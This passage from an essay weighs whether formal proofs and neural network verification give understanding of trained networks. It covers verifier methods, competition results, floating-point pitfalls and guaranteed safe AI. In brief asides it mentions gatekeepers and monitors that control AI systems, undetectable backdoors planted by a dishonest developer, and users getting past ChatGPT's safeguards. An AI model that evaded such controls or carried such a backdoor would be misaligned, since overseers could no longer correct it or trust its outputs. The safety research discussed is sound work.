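For C-RASP in general, no algorithm can compute how long the training strings have to be. Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, avoid this problem by fixing the precision and leaving out position markers. They prove that if two such transformers agree on every string up to a length $C$, they agree on all strings. They give two formulas for $C$, and the smaller value is enough. For a 12-layer model with 16-bit arithmetic, 64 numbers per attention head and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, both formulas give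 more than $10^{47}$ tokens, even with an unspecified constant set to 1, which is far too long to train on. The theory also predicts that, for a given total amount of text, a few long training strings can work better than many short ones, and their experiments on small models support this.

### The same theorem for trained and random weights

The XOR proof shows that a single threshold unit can give at most three correct answers out of four. This limit is the same for each of the following three units. One outputs 1 when at least one input is 1, and errs on XOR only when both inputs are 1. Another outputs 1 unless both inputs are 1, and errs only when both are 0. A third has arbitrary, untrained weights and always outputs 0. Someone who knew only the proof could not tell the units apart or say which inputs each one gets wrong.

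Any theorem that no network of some architecture can do $B$ is true of both the trained network and the same architecture with random weights. For example, the TC⁰ theorem applies equally to a transformer that writes working software and to a copy with random weights that produces gibberish. It therefore cannot express anything we know about the trained transformer in particular, so a defender of the strong version cannot count it as the formal analysis that understanding requires.

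The TC⁰ theorem also constrains real models less than it appears to, because TC⁰ is defined by how network size grows with input length, and a real model has a maximum input length. Up to any fixed length, a large enough network with a few layers could in principle store every answer in a table. A transformer of fixed size that answers in one pass must fail at any problem outside TC⁰ at some input length, but the theorem does not give that length, which might exceed the model's maximum. Tools can remove the limit altogether, since a model that can run code can compute the parity of a million digits with one line.

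Some of these results let us predict and explain failures. Someone who knows the C-RASP results can predict, before training, that a transformer trained on short strings will probably fail at parity on longer ones, and that retraining from different random weights will probably not help. Inspecting a single failing network would not establish this, because its failure might be an accident of one training run. I think this clearly counts as understanding, though of how networks are built and trained rather than of a particular trained network. The TC⁰ theorem helps people understand the architecture, and the C-RASP results help them understand the architecture and training together. The C-RASP theorem is about an idealised learner, however, so we also need the experiments to justify applying it to ordinary training.

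Researchers can also use the theory to look for the algorithm a particular trained network has learned. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, rewrite a small trained transformer as a very long program in a language related to C-RASP. They then delete and simplify parts of the program, and count the result as a success if it still gives the network's answers on at least 90% of sampled inputs. For a four-layer network that finds the most frequent character in a string, this reduced a program of 16,201,616 lines to three. The method worked for all eight algorithmic tasks on which networks showed length generalisation and for none of the three on which they did not. Among formal languages, it worked for nine of the 14 with length generalisation and none of the other three. A three-line program does distinguish a trained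 network from a random one, but the evidence that it matches the network comes from sampling and is not a proof.

Class-wide bounds are more useful to the modest version of the criterion, in which formal analysis is used to test explanations. Anyone who explains a single threshold unit as computing XOR is wrong, and we can know this without running the unit. Similarly, if the standard conjecture about TC⁰ is true, anyone who claims to have found a general method inside a transformer for tracking five objects through any number of rearrangements in a single pass is wrong. But a bound on a whole class of networks cannot show that an explanation of one of them is right.

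## Proofs about a single trained network

A theorem about an architecture holds for any weights, trained or random, so a proof about one trained network has to use that network's weights. The search for such proofs is called neural network verification. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) states the problem in general form: given a network, a condition defining the inputs of interest (the domain) and a condition defining unsafe outputs, determine whether any input in the domain leads to an unsafe output.

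A verifier is a program that tries to answer this question. To answer "no", it should return the offending input as a counterexample, and to answer "yes", it needs a proof. If it runs out of time, it answers "unknown".

### One small network, three methods

Consider a network with one input and two ReLU units:

$$y=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x),\qquad -1\le x\le 1.$$

This equals the absolute value of $x$, so $y$ is never more than 1. There are three standard methods for trying to prove a limit like this from the weights.

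Interval arithmetic computes a range for each quantity in turn. Both $x$ and $-x$ lie between −1 and 1, so each ReLU lies between 0 and 1, and their sum lies between 0 and 2. This proves that $y$ is at most 2, but the bound is loose. For $y$ to reach 2, both units would have to output 1, which would require $x$ to be both 1 and −1. Interval arithmetic does not rule this out because it keeps a separate range for each unit and ignores that both depend on the same $x$.

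Case splitting bounds $y$ separately for each sign of $x$. If $x\ge 0$, the second unit outputs 0 and $y=x\le 1$. If $x\le 0$, the first unit outputs 0 and $y=-x\le 1$. The two cases cover the domain, so $y$ is at most 1.

Linear relaxation replaces each ReLU with a straight line that is never below it. Between −1 and 1, the line through the endpoints of the ReLU's graph gives $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)\le\frac{x+1}{2}$, and in the same way $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)\le\frac{1-x}{2}$. Adding these gives

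$$y\le\frac{x+1}{2}+\frac{1-x}{2}=1.$$

The $x$ terms cancel because the lines, unlike the intervals, still depend on $x$. This proves the true limit without any cases.

Relaxation does not always work this well. Suppose two separate units both compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and the network subtracts one from the other, so the output is always 0. Bounding the output from above requires an upper line for the first unit and a lower line for the second. Any line $\alpha x$ with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 stays on or below the ReLU. The best choice is $\alpha=\frac12$, which gives an upper bound of $\frac{x+1}{2}-\frac{x}{2}=\frac12$. Splitting on the sign of $x$ gives the true answer, 0. *Theoretical Barriers in Neural Network Verification*, an online guide, calls this limit the convex barrier. The upper line is already the tightest possible for a single unit, so a better bound requires splitting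 into cases or treating several units together.

### Twenty copies of the network

Take 20 copies of the first network, each with its own input, and add up their outputs. The true limit is 20, but interval arithmetic proves only an upper bound of 40. Blind case splitting goes through every combination of signs, which takes $2^{20}=1{,}048{,}576$ cases. Someone who notices that the copies share nothing can bound each one separately with two cases and add the results, which takes only 40 cases. Relaxation also proves the bound of 20, without splitting into cases.

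Twenty copies of the subtracting network are harder to verify. Their total output is always 0, but relaxation proves only that it is at most 10. Each copy that a verifier splits lowers the bound by ½ and doubles the number of cases. Proving a limit of 5 this way takes 1,024 cases, and proving the true limit of 0 takes 1,048,576. A verifier that recognizes that the copies are separate needs only 40 cases to prove the limit of 0.

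The computation needed to prove a tight bound therefore depends on how much of the network's structure the proof uses. Researchers who build proofs from a reverse-engineered algorithm rely on this.

### From Reluplex to branch and bound

Guy Katz and colleagues published Reluplex, an early verifier for ReLU networks, in 2017. It extends the simplex method, a standard way of solving systems of linear inequalities. Reluplex lets the input and output of a unit temporarily break the ReLU rule, repairs these violations one at a time, and splits the problem into cases only when a unit needs repair too often. Katz and colleagues tried it on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has five inputs and 300 units. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*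 that the original running times ranged from seconds to days, and that some runs never finished.

Abstract interpretation comes from the analysis of ordinary software. It encloses all the values a layer could produce in a simple shape, then computes a new shape for each later layer. If the shape is a box, this is interval arithmetic, and the overestimate can grow exponentially with the number of layers. A zonotope is a shape that also records how quantities vary together. For example, if two units both equal $x$, and $x$ lies between −1 and 1, a box allows their difference to be anything from −2 to 2, while a zonotope gives exactly 0. The verifiers PyRAT and CORA use zonotopes.

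The most successful tools combine relaxation with case splitting, an approach called bound propagation with branch and bound. The leading one is α,β-CROWN, which came first in the verification competition in both 2025 and 2026. Its basic procedure is:

1. Replace each ReLU with an upper and a lower line, and carry these lines through the network to get a bound on the output.
2. Adjust the slopes of the lines (the $\alpha$ above) to make the bound as tight as possible.
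3. If the bound is still too loose, choose a unit and split the problem into two cases, one where the unit's input is positive and one where it is negative.
4. Bound each case again, using the extra information about the sign. Drop the cases in which the property now holds, and split the rest.

The proof is complete when no cases are left. A unit whose input has the same sign everywhere in the domain is already linear there, so it needs no lines and no splitting. Shrinking the domain makes more units linear, so proofs about small domains are usually much easier.

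### How far verifiers reach

Researchers have held the verification competition, VNN-COMP, every year since 2020. In 2026, its main track had 3,373 cases from 467 networks. Each tool ran on a single rented machine, with time limits of minutes. The tool α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 cases, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. But 1,080 of the cases came from one benchmark with networks of about 4,000 weights, and α,β-CROWN settled them all. Without that benchmark, it settled 91%.

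These are some of the results that Ladner and colleagues report for α,β-CROWN:

| Networks | Weights | Proved | Refuted | Not settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (aircraft advice) | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| safeNLP (sentence classifiers) | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| VGGNet16 (photographs) | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| TinyImageNet residual network (photographs) | 3.6 million | 139 | 38 | 23 |
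| CIFAR-100 residual networks (photographs) | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Small vision transformers (photographs) | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign networks with mostly two-valued weights | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |

ACAS Xu problems that once took days, or that the tools could not solve at all, are now all solved within a limit of 116 seconds.

The number of weights is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGGNet16 is almost 2,000 times larger than the vision transformers, yet α,β-CROWN settled every case for it and left more than a third of the transformer cases open. One reason is that some of the VGGNet16 cases allow only a single pixel to change, which leaves most units with a fixed sign. Another is that straight lines fit the functions used in attention less well than they fit a ReLU. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed the transformer cases, had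 also removed those that a simple method could prove and those where an attack found a counterexample. α,β-CROWN therefore proved 62% of the harder cases that remained.

Even so, these transformers have just two or three layers, classify only about 60% of their test images correctly, and use a simpler kind of normalisation than usual.

A verifier called ACT returned "proved" for all 200 transformer cases. Ladner and colleagues warn that this benchmark may not expose an unsound verifier, since it contains few if any cases with counterexamples. The organisers penalised ten of ACT's results on other benchmarks, so its transformer result needs independent confirmation. They also penalised α,β-CROWN once, on a benchmark with deliberately hidden counterexamples. The methods are sound on paper, but the programs that implement them can have bugs.

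Vibecheck came second. Researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and it settled 3,108 cases without a penalty.

Developers can also train networks to be easier to verify, but this makes them less accurate. One competition benchmark used six image classifiers trained in this way. The best of them on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, was right on 83.5% of test images. For 66% of the images, α,β-CROWN could prove that it would stay right if every colour value changed by up to 2/255 of the full scale. The corresponding network for changes of up to 8/255 was right on 57% of images, and α,β-CROWN could prove this for 35%. Ordinary training reaches about 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10, according to *Theoretical Barriers in Neural Network Verification*.

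For language models, the evidence is weaker. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes a method for checking whether the next token that GPT-2 predicts stays the same when the numbers representing the text change slightly. GPT-2 has 124 million weights, far fewer than today's leading models. For changes of up to 0.002, the method certified 54% of 50 samples with one safety margin and 40% with a wider one. The researchers searched for counterexamples and found that some certificates issued with the narrower margin were false. With the wider margin, they found no false certificates in 450 checks on GPT-2 and a smaller model. This is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that the wider margin prevents false certificates.

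### Most proofs cover a small neighbourhood

Most of these results about images concern local robustness, which means that the network's answer is stable near a given input. If $x_0$ is a photograph and $\varepsilon$ is the largest change allowed in any colour value, the property is

$$\text{for every } x \text{ with } \max_i |x_i-x_{0,i}|\le\varepsilon,\quad f \text{ gives } x \text{ the same label as } x_0.$$

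Such a proof covers far more inputs than testing could. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 colour values, each with 256 levels. If every value may move up or down by one level, a single photograph of a cat has around $10^{1{,}466}$ variants. However, these are all nearly the same picture, and a second photograph of the same cat, taken a moment later, would normally be outside the neighbourhood.

Local robustness is also weak evidence of skill. A network that answers "cat" to every input is perfectly robust around every photograph of a cat. Certified accuracy, such as the 66% above, is more informative because it also requires the answers to be right. But the proofs cover individual test images, and applying the figure to new images relies on the usual statistical assumption that they will be similar.

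Proofs focus on small neighbourhoods partly for computational reasons and partly because the property to be proved must be stated exactly. Nobody has a formula for which images show a cat, but researchers can say that an invisible change to a picture of a cat leaves it a picture of a cat. Local robustness is therefore the part of correct recognition that they can specify exactly.

Broader proofs are possible when a network has few inputs and people can state what it should do. The ACAS Xu properties cover ranges of flight situations. Other competition benchmarks test whether a network's output always rises when a certain input rises, or whether the predicted remaining life of an aircraft part stays within an expected range.

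The cersyve benchmark has the broadest properties, because they must hold in every state within the bounds of a control system. Its networks have between two and six inputs and at most about 4,000 weights. One of the properties is forward invariance, which means a system in the safe region at one step is still there at the next. If this holds for every safe state, the system stays safe however long it runs. α,β-CROWN settled all 12 cases, proving six and finding counterexamples to the other six.

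Verifiers can also compare two networks, which doesn't require a formal definition of a concept such as "cat". Hadad and colleagues use such comparisons to test explanations from mechanistic interpretability, where researchers often explain a behaviour by pointing to a circuit, a small part of the network that they believe is responsible for it. They copy the circuit, fix everything outside it at constant values, and join the copy to the full network so that both receive the same input. They then use the verifier α,β-CROWN to prove that the two outputs never differ by more than a chosen tolerance for any input in a chosen neighbourhood.

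In experiments on image models, circuits that other methods had found by sampling stopped matching the network after even tiny changes to the input. This applies the modest version of the criterion, which uses proof to test an explanation rather than to provide one.

### Limits in principle

*Theoretical Barriers in Neural Network Verification* explains that deciding whether a counterexample exists when verifying a ReLU network is NP-complete. A proposed counterexample is easy to check, but a fast method for finding one in every network that has one would also give a fast method for every other problem whose solutions are easy to check. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

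One of the competition's benchmarks shows where the difficulty comes from. Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester built it by turning random logical formulas into ReLU networks. Each formula is a list of clauses such as "$p$ or $q$ or not $r$", and the problem is to find values that make every clause true. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, the unit $\mathrm{ReLU}(r-p-q)$ outputs 1 when this clause is false and 0 when it is true. With one such unit per clause, their outputs sum to 0 exactly when the whole formula is true. Further units rule out inputs other than 0 and 1. A verifier that can always tell whether this sum reaches 0 can therefore solve any formula of this kind.

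NP-completeness concerns the worst case, however. Four of the tools solved all 100 of Manino's networks, which had up to 100 variables.

A less familiar consequence is that a claim that a network cannot do something may have no short proof, although a single example is enough to prove that it can. Most complexity theorists believe that NP differs from coNP, the class of problems in which a "no" answer is easy to check. If so, then for any proof system whose proofs a computer can check quickly, and any fixed power of the network's size, some ReLU networks have limits that cannot be proved within that length.

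Accepting looser bounds does not always help. According to the same guide, it is NP-hard even to estimate, within any constant factor, how far an input can move before the network's answer changes.

Rice's theorem does not apply to a network that performs a fixed number of operations and then stops, although it is often taken to be an even stronger obstacle. The theorem states that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. It depends on the possibility that a program runs forever. If a network's domain is finite, someone could in principle check any property by running the network on every input, though for CIFAR-10 images that would mean about $10^{7{,}398}$ runs. Continuous domains need not be an obstacle either, because a network with $k$ ReLU units has at most $2^k$ combinations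 of active and inactive units and is linear within each of them. This is why Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, can list PyRAT as complete for ReLU networks, given enough time.

The argument from enumeration no longer works for a model that runs in a loop and can read from and write to an unlimited external memory. Such a system can carry out any computation, so Rice's theorem applies to questions about what it will eventually do. No method can answer these questions for every such system, but the answers may still be provable for particular systems. For example, proving forward invariance for a single step proves it for any number of steps.

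Cryptography sets a different limit. Goldwasser and colleagues showed in 2022 that, under standard assumptions, a dishonest developer can plant some behaviours in a network that no efficient method can detect.

### Whether the limits count against the criterion

None of these results refutes the formal criterion outright. NP-completeness and Rice's theorem are about methods that must work for every network or program, while the criterion is about understanding a particular one. Both results apply to ordinary software too, yet programmers understand many programs and can prove things about some of them. The 20 copies of the small network would be too hard for a verifier that splits without using their structure, but they are easy for anyone who sees how they are built. Nobody knows how much structure of this kind large trained networks contain.

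Manino's networks are a problem for the strong version, under which understanding a network requires a formal analysis. If one were built from a random formula with 10,000 variables, an engineer could explain the purpose of every unit in a few sentences and predict the output for any input by reading the formula. By most standards, that engineer understands the network very well. But if the formula is hard enough, they may be unable to tell whether the sum ever reaches 0, so they lack a proof of what the network cannot do.

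A defender could reply that the engineer understands the design but not its limits. This is consistent, but it means someone can know how every part of a network works and still not understand it. The defender has to choose which properties need proofs anyway, and could leave this one out. Doing so would give up the idea that understanding a network means knowing everything it can and cannot do.

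The graded version has a different problem, because two networks that compute exactly the same function can differ in how hard they are to verify. The competition's Relusplitter benchmark uses this by rewriting existing networks so that more units can change sign within the domain while every output stays the same. A simple way to do this is to replace a number $z$ with $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-z)$, which equals $z$ but adds two units that a verifier may have to split. α,β-CROWN settled all 120 cases, but weaker tools left many unsettled.

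So the length of a proof depends partly on the tool that finds it and on how the network was written down. Supporters of the graded version can avoid this by using the shortest possible proof, which could begin by removing the extra units. But there is no practical way to find the shortest proof in general, so a long proof may only mean that nobody has found a shorter one. A short proof is firmer evidence, because the shortest possible proof can't be any longer than it.

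Some writers go further and argue that people cannot fully understand the most capable networks. Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, reasons that a complete explanation of a language model would be a set of human-readable rules, which would amount to an expert system, the kind of rule-based program that engineers wrote in the 1980s. Expert systems are much weaker than language models, so Cheng concludes that no such set of rules can cover what makes language models valuable.

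The weak step is the comparison with expert systems. Their failure shows that the rules engineers wrote by hand were not enough, but not that every readable set of rules would fail, especially if researchers extracted the rules from a trained network instead of interviewing experts. Cheng also cites a theorem that any explanation much simpler than a model must be wrong on some inputs. The theorem, like Lillicrap and Kording's argument about compactness, counts against a short and complete description but not against bounds. For instance, the six cersyve proofs establish that certain properties hold in every state a controller can encounter, without a readable set of rules for everything the networks compute.

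## From the proved property to the system in use

The cersyve proofs cover every state of a control system, but only as the system's equations describe it. To prove that each safe state leads to another safe state, a verifier needs a formula for how the system moves from one step to the next. If the formula for a drone leaves out the wind, a real drone can drift out of the safe region even though the proof is correct.

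People can therefore have a bound that is true, tight and broad and still not learn what they wanted to know. The proved property may not be the one they care about, or the model of the surroundings may be wrong. The computer may round numbers that the proof treats as exact, or someone may change the system after the proof.

### Properties that nobody can state exactly

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, consider a chatbot that should never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on who follows it and in what circumstances, so a formal version of this rule would need a very detailed model of the world. A weaker rule is that the chatbot never gives advice it believes to be harmful, but proving that would require a reliable way to extract beliefs from a network. People also disagree about borderline cases of harm.

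"Deceptive" is just as hard to formalise. Deceiving someone usually means trying to make them believe something you know is false, so a specification would need formal definitions of both knowledge and intention. Requiring truth instead would not reliably prevent deception. Andrew Dickson points out in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a genuine photograph can mislead people when someone presents it out of context.

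Developers can prove a simpler property instead, such as that a chatbot never outputs any of 10,000 listed sentences. But a paraphrase of one of those sentences could do the same harm. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) give a more promising example in *Provably Safe Systems*, that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. They consider this quite easy to write formally. However, an attacker who tricks an employee into revealing a password has valid credentials, so the computer could meet the specification and still let the attacker in.

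Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications from level 0, which means no specification, to level 7, which would encode everything humans might want in every context. Engineers already write level 3 specifications, which cover limited properties, for robots, drones and medical devices. At level 4, a logical formula relies on neural networks to recognise concepts that people can't define, such as "harm". A proof can then refer to harm, but its reliability depends on how well the network classifies harm, and someone has to understand that network as well as the one being verified.

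### False models of the world

A proof about a network alone can only relate its inputs to its outputs. To prove anything about what happens as a result, one also needs a world model, a mathematical description of how the outputs affect the surroundings.

Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for what an imperfect model costs. Suppose a proof covers $n$ steps, and at each step the model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$. Then the real system meets the specification with probability at least

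$$(1-\varepsilon)^n.$$

If the model is wrong at one step in 1,000, a proof about 1,000 steps guarantees success with only 37% probability. Raising this to 99% would require an error rate of at most about one step in 100,000.

A model can also be wrong from the start. Suppose a company plans to test an AI system's hacking skills on a practice network. Before the test, someone assumes the network is isolated and proves that nothing the system does can affect an outside computer. If the network in fact has a working internet connection, the proof is still valid, but it doesn't apply to the test because its assumption is false.

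Dickson's main example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a verification tool called PropCheck to guarantee that bugs in the onboard software would not make it fail. The guarantee did not cover the physical landing, or even a defective transistor in the computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis Dickson cites attributes about 20% of the risk to software. On these figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from about 50% to about 40%.

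### Rounded numbers

Computers usually store numbers in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds the result of each operation. For example, the proof about the hand-made ten-weight network covers the pair 1 and $1+10^{-20}$, but a computer using the common 64-bit format stores both as 1, so both positions score 0 and neither wins.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that rounding can make a verifier's claims false in practice. They trained small networks on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and took 32 images from each. They dimmed each image until a verifier could only just prove that the network's answer was stable, then searched nearby for an image that the network, running on an ordinary computer, classified differently. They tried five standard ways of running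 each network and found a counterexample in 82 of the 320 cases. Because they had adjusted the images to the edge of what the verifier could prove, this is not the failure rate for ordinary images.

The order of operations also matters. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives the example of $2^{53}+1-2^{53}$. In 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, working from left to right gives 0, because the computer rounds away the 1. Subtracting first gives 1. Processors that work in parallel may add numbers in a different order on each run, so the same network can give different outputs for the same input. A verifier that uses exact arithmetic does not solve this problem, because the network in use still rounds. Szász and colleagues also built networks whose behaviour depends on the precision or order of the arithmetic, and these networks misled every verifier they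 tested.

One might hope that looser methods leave enough of a margin to absorb the rounding. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested this on a fast method that uses a single number $L$, a limit on how quickly the lead of the winning score can change as the input moves. If the lead at an input is $m$, the method certifies that input against changes of size up to $\varepsilon$ when

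$$m>L\varepsilon.$$

For three ordinary trained networks, Murray found false certificates only when the allowed change was at most about two millionths. A search of the certified test images found none when the allowed change was a usual size. But someone who controls the weights can make the rounding errors much larger. Manipulating the digit classifier's weights lowered its test accuracy only from 98.40% to 98.33%, but Murray found counterexamples for 24 of the manipulated network's 9,549 certified images. For a similarly manipulated CIFAR-10 network, Murray found counterexamples for 7.9% of certified images.

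Murray's remedy is to require the lead to exceed $L\varepsilon$ by a proved limit on how far rounding can shift the scores anywhere in the neighbourhood. The new certifier rejected every certificate for which Murray had a counterexample, and took only milliseconds per image. On most networks it certified almost as many images as before. The drop was larger on CIFAR-10, but extra measurements before deployment recovered most of it. The theory covers only simple feed-forward networks under standard rounding rules. Still, rounding seems to be the easiest of these problems to solve, because engineers can state exactly how a processor rounds, and it also seems to matter least for networks that nobody has tampered with.

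### Changes after the proof

A proof about one set of weights does not automatically apply after further training. The property may still hold, but someone has to check it again. This is easy with a method as fast as Murray's, but slower verifiers could seriously delay developers who update a model often.

Giving a system new tools causes a different problem, because the bound can stay true while its consequences change. Suppose a network's output controls how far a valve opens, and a proof shows that the output never exceeds 10. If an engineer fits a valve twice as wide, the bound still holds but the flow may double. Similarly, a proved limit on the text a language model writes has different consequences once another program runs that text as commands.

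People also need to know that the proof is about the system they are using. Dickson asks how the owner of a DNA synthesis machine could know that its circuits match the ones in the proof, with no defects or secret changes. Someone who uses a chatbot over the internet can't inspect the machine. Ammann (2026) treats this as an unsolved problem in *Safeguarded AI*, the plan for a British research programme. One technique she mentions is the zero-knowledge proof, which lets a company prove a claim without revealing the confidential information behind it.

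### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want to deal with these gaps by stating the assumptions as part of the guarantee. They call a system "guaranteed safe" if it comes with a quantitative guarantee based on three components:

- A world model $M$ describes how the system affects its surroundings, including what is uncertain.
- A safety specification $S$ defines which effects are acceptable.
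- A verifier establishes how far the system satisfies $S$ according to $M$.

The strongest guarantee is a proof that the system always satisfies $S$. A weaker one limits the probability of a violation:

$$\Pr_M[\text{the system violates } S]\le\delta.$$

The subscript means that this is a probability according to the model. It applies to the world only if $M$ is accurate or conservative.

Dalrymple and colleagues begin their argument for the approach with the limits of testing. Testers examined ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways round its safeguards within a day of its release. They compare this with the history of bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but better theory later reduced the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade. The comparison supports using theory, but not necessarily proof, since structural engineers' calculations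 are, as Dickson notes, estimates rather than guarantees.

Dalrymple and colleagues state that such a guarantee is possible "even if the AI system remains uninterpretable". For example, a network could propose settings for a power station while a small, separate program, often called a gatekeeper, blocks every setting that lacks a proof of safety.

Tegmark and Omohundro expect that powerful deployed systems will generally not be neural networks, because the workings of language models seem "far too messy" to verify easily. They propose that AI discover useful algorithms and then write them as proof-carrying code, which is ordinary software with a proof that it meets its specification. Secure hardware would run only such code. In some cases, researchers could use mechanistic interpretability to turn a trained network into proof-carrying code. The three-line program that Huang and colleagues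 extracted from a small transformer is a modest step in this direction, but they checked it against the network by sampling, not by proof.

### Criticism and replies

Dickson's strongest examples come from biology. Tegmark and Omohundro want AI to refuse to synthesise biological designs that are not "provably safe for humans". Dickson argues that the only way to predict precisely what a new virus would do is to simulate it in a whole human body over several years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has an estimated 36 trillion cells. Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes the same objection in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, where he calls such modelling "wildly past the state of the art".

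A commenter on Dickson's essay replied that the proposals include narrower goals, such as a synthesis machine that provably cannot make certain pathogens. If the specification is a list of forbidden sequences, proving this requires no model of the human body. The reply is good, and the narrower goal looks achievable, but Tegmark and Omohundro also asked for the broader goal that Dickson addressed. A list of known pathogens would not stop a new one. Allowing only approved sequences would, but it would also block harmless ones that nobody had reviewed.

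Dickson also describes advocates as hoping to guarantee failure rates of 0%. Martinez Suñe objected that the approach does not depend on this. That is correct about Dalrymple and colleagues, who allow for limits on the probability of harm. But someone still has to derive those limits from a model, so the objection about biology remains.

Dalrymple and colleagues respond to doubts about modelling by pointing out that every safety strategy relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model only makes these beliefs explicit. This is an advantage because other people can then examine the beliefs, but they may still be false.

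Another dispute is whether monitoring a running system is still useful when there is a safety guarantee. The guarantee depends on a world model, so monitoring can detect when observations no longer fit that model. Ammann's 2026 plan includes monitoring for this purpose. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, Ammann's reply to the critics, wrote that monitoring would be "entirely pointless" if there really were a guarantee, which would be right if the guarantee were unconditional.

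### Safeguarded AI in 2026

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds Safeguarded AI, a programme that Dalrymple led and Ammann now directs. Its original plan, from early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do economically valuable work under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through gatekeepers.

The programme has since changed course twice. In November 2025, ARIA announced in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* that it had cancelled a planned phase of machine learning research. Dalrymple explained that general-purpose models were improving faster than he had expected and would probably acquire many of the necessary skills anyway. ARIA moved £18 million from the cancelled phase to tools for writing and checking formal models and proofs. By May 2026, Ammann considered timely international agreement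 on gatekeepers "less likely", and the programme had turned to making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. According to ARIA's programme page, eight new projects will share £22 million to test whether AI can help produce proofs for widely used software and hardware.

Cybersecurity is a sensible place to start, because software is easier to write specifications for and its surroundings are easier to model. In an earlier American programme, verified components such as seL4, the core of an operating system, withstood sustained attacks by expert testers, even on a crewed helicopter. Dickson also expects verified code to be worthwhile, and the change of focus fits his view that guarantees about software are much more realistic than guarantees about the physical world. ARIA still hopes to reach power grids and medical devices later. Its programme is due to end in 2027.

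A direct proof that a neural network keeps a power grid stable may be infeasible, so Ammann suggests using AI to search for a certificate that is easier to check. The standard example is a Lyapunov function, a quantity like energy that falls at every step until the system settles. If a system halves its distance $x$ from the target at each step, then $x^2$ is a Lyapunov function, because each step divides it by four. For a power grid, the certificate would still depend on equations for the grid.

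### What such a proof shows about the network

A bound shows understanding only of the property and setting it covers, so the strong version of the formal criterion has to define understanding relative to both. A person might understand a drone's controller with respect to staying inside a region in still air, but not understand what it does in wind. Under the graded version, a tight bound is good evidence of understanding only if the model is also accurate, because a bound can match the true value in the model exactly and still be wrong about the machine. The modest version needs the least adjustment, because researchers can state the property and setting before they test an explanation.

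The gatekeeper is a harder case for the view that proving something about a system means understanding the network inside it. If the gatekeeper blocks every unsafe setting, the power station stays safe whatever weights the network has, even random ones. As with the theorems about whole architectures, we learn nothing from this guarantee about what training produced. Guaranteed safe AI could therefore succeed completely without improving our understanding of the networks.

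## Whether knowing what must happen is knowing why

Suppose a proof is about the trained network itself and not a gatekeeper, its assumptions are true, and it covers everything the network does. On the strong version of the formal criterion, anyone who has this proof understands the network, because a formal analysis is sufficient for understanding. The argument for this has two premises and a conclusion:

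1. To understand a system is to be able to say what it would do under varied conditions.
2. Someone with a complete formal analysis of a system can say what it would do under varied conditions.
3. So someone with a complete formal analysis of a system understands it.

The conclusion follows only if "able to say" means the same thing in both premises. It could mean being able to look up the answer or seeing how the answer comes about.

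### What understanding requires beyond correct answers

The first premise is partly right, since we doubt that someone understands a car's brakes if they have no idea what would happen on a wet road. But the premise is too generous if looking up the answer is enough. Researchers can already look up a language model's answer to any prompt by running the model, and they still say they do not understand it. Nguyen lists predictability and explainability as separate criteria for scientific understanding, which suggests that even good predictions are only part of understanding.

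The philosopher James Woodward argues in *Making Things Happen* (2003) that an explanation must answer "what-if-things-had-been-different" questions. Khalifa, in *The Role of Explanation in Understanding*, illustrates this with Charlie, who knows that Jones got a job and had more experience than the other candidates. If Charlie has no idea whether Jones would have got the job without that experience, he is hardly in a position to know that Jones got it because of the experience.

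Questions of this kind can also be about changes to a system's parts. Compare two small networks:

$$y=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)\qquad\text{and}\qquad y=2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-x.$$

Both networks output the absolute value of $x$ for every $x$. Suppose the unit computing $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ breaks and always outputs 0. When $x$ is 1, the first network outputs 0 and the second outputs −1. Someone who has proved only that the output is always the absolute value of $x$ cannot say which will happen. A defender of the strong version can extend the analysis by treating each possible fault as another input, but they then have to describe how the network is built as well as what it can and cannot do.

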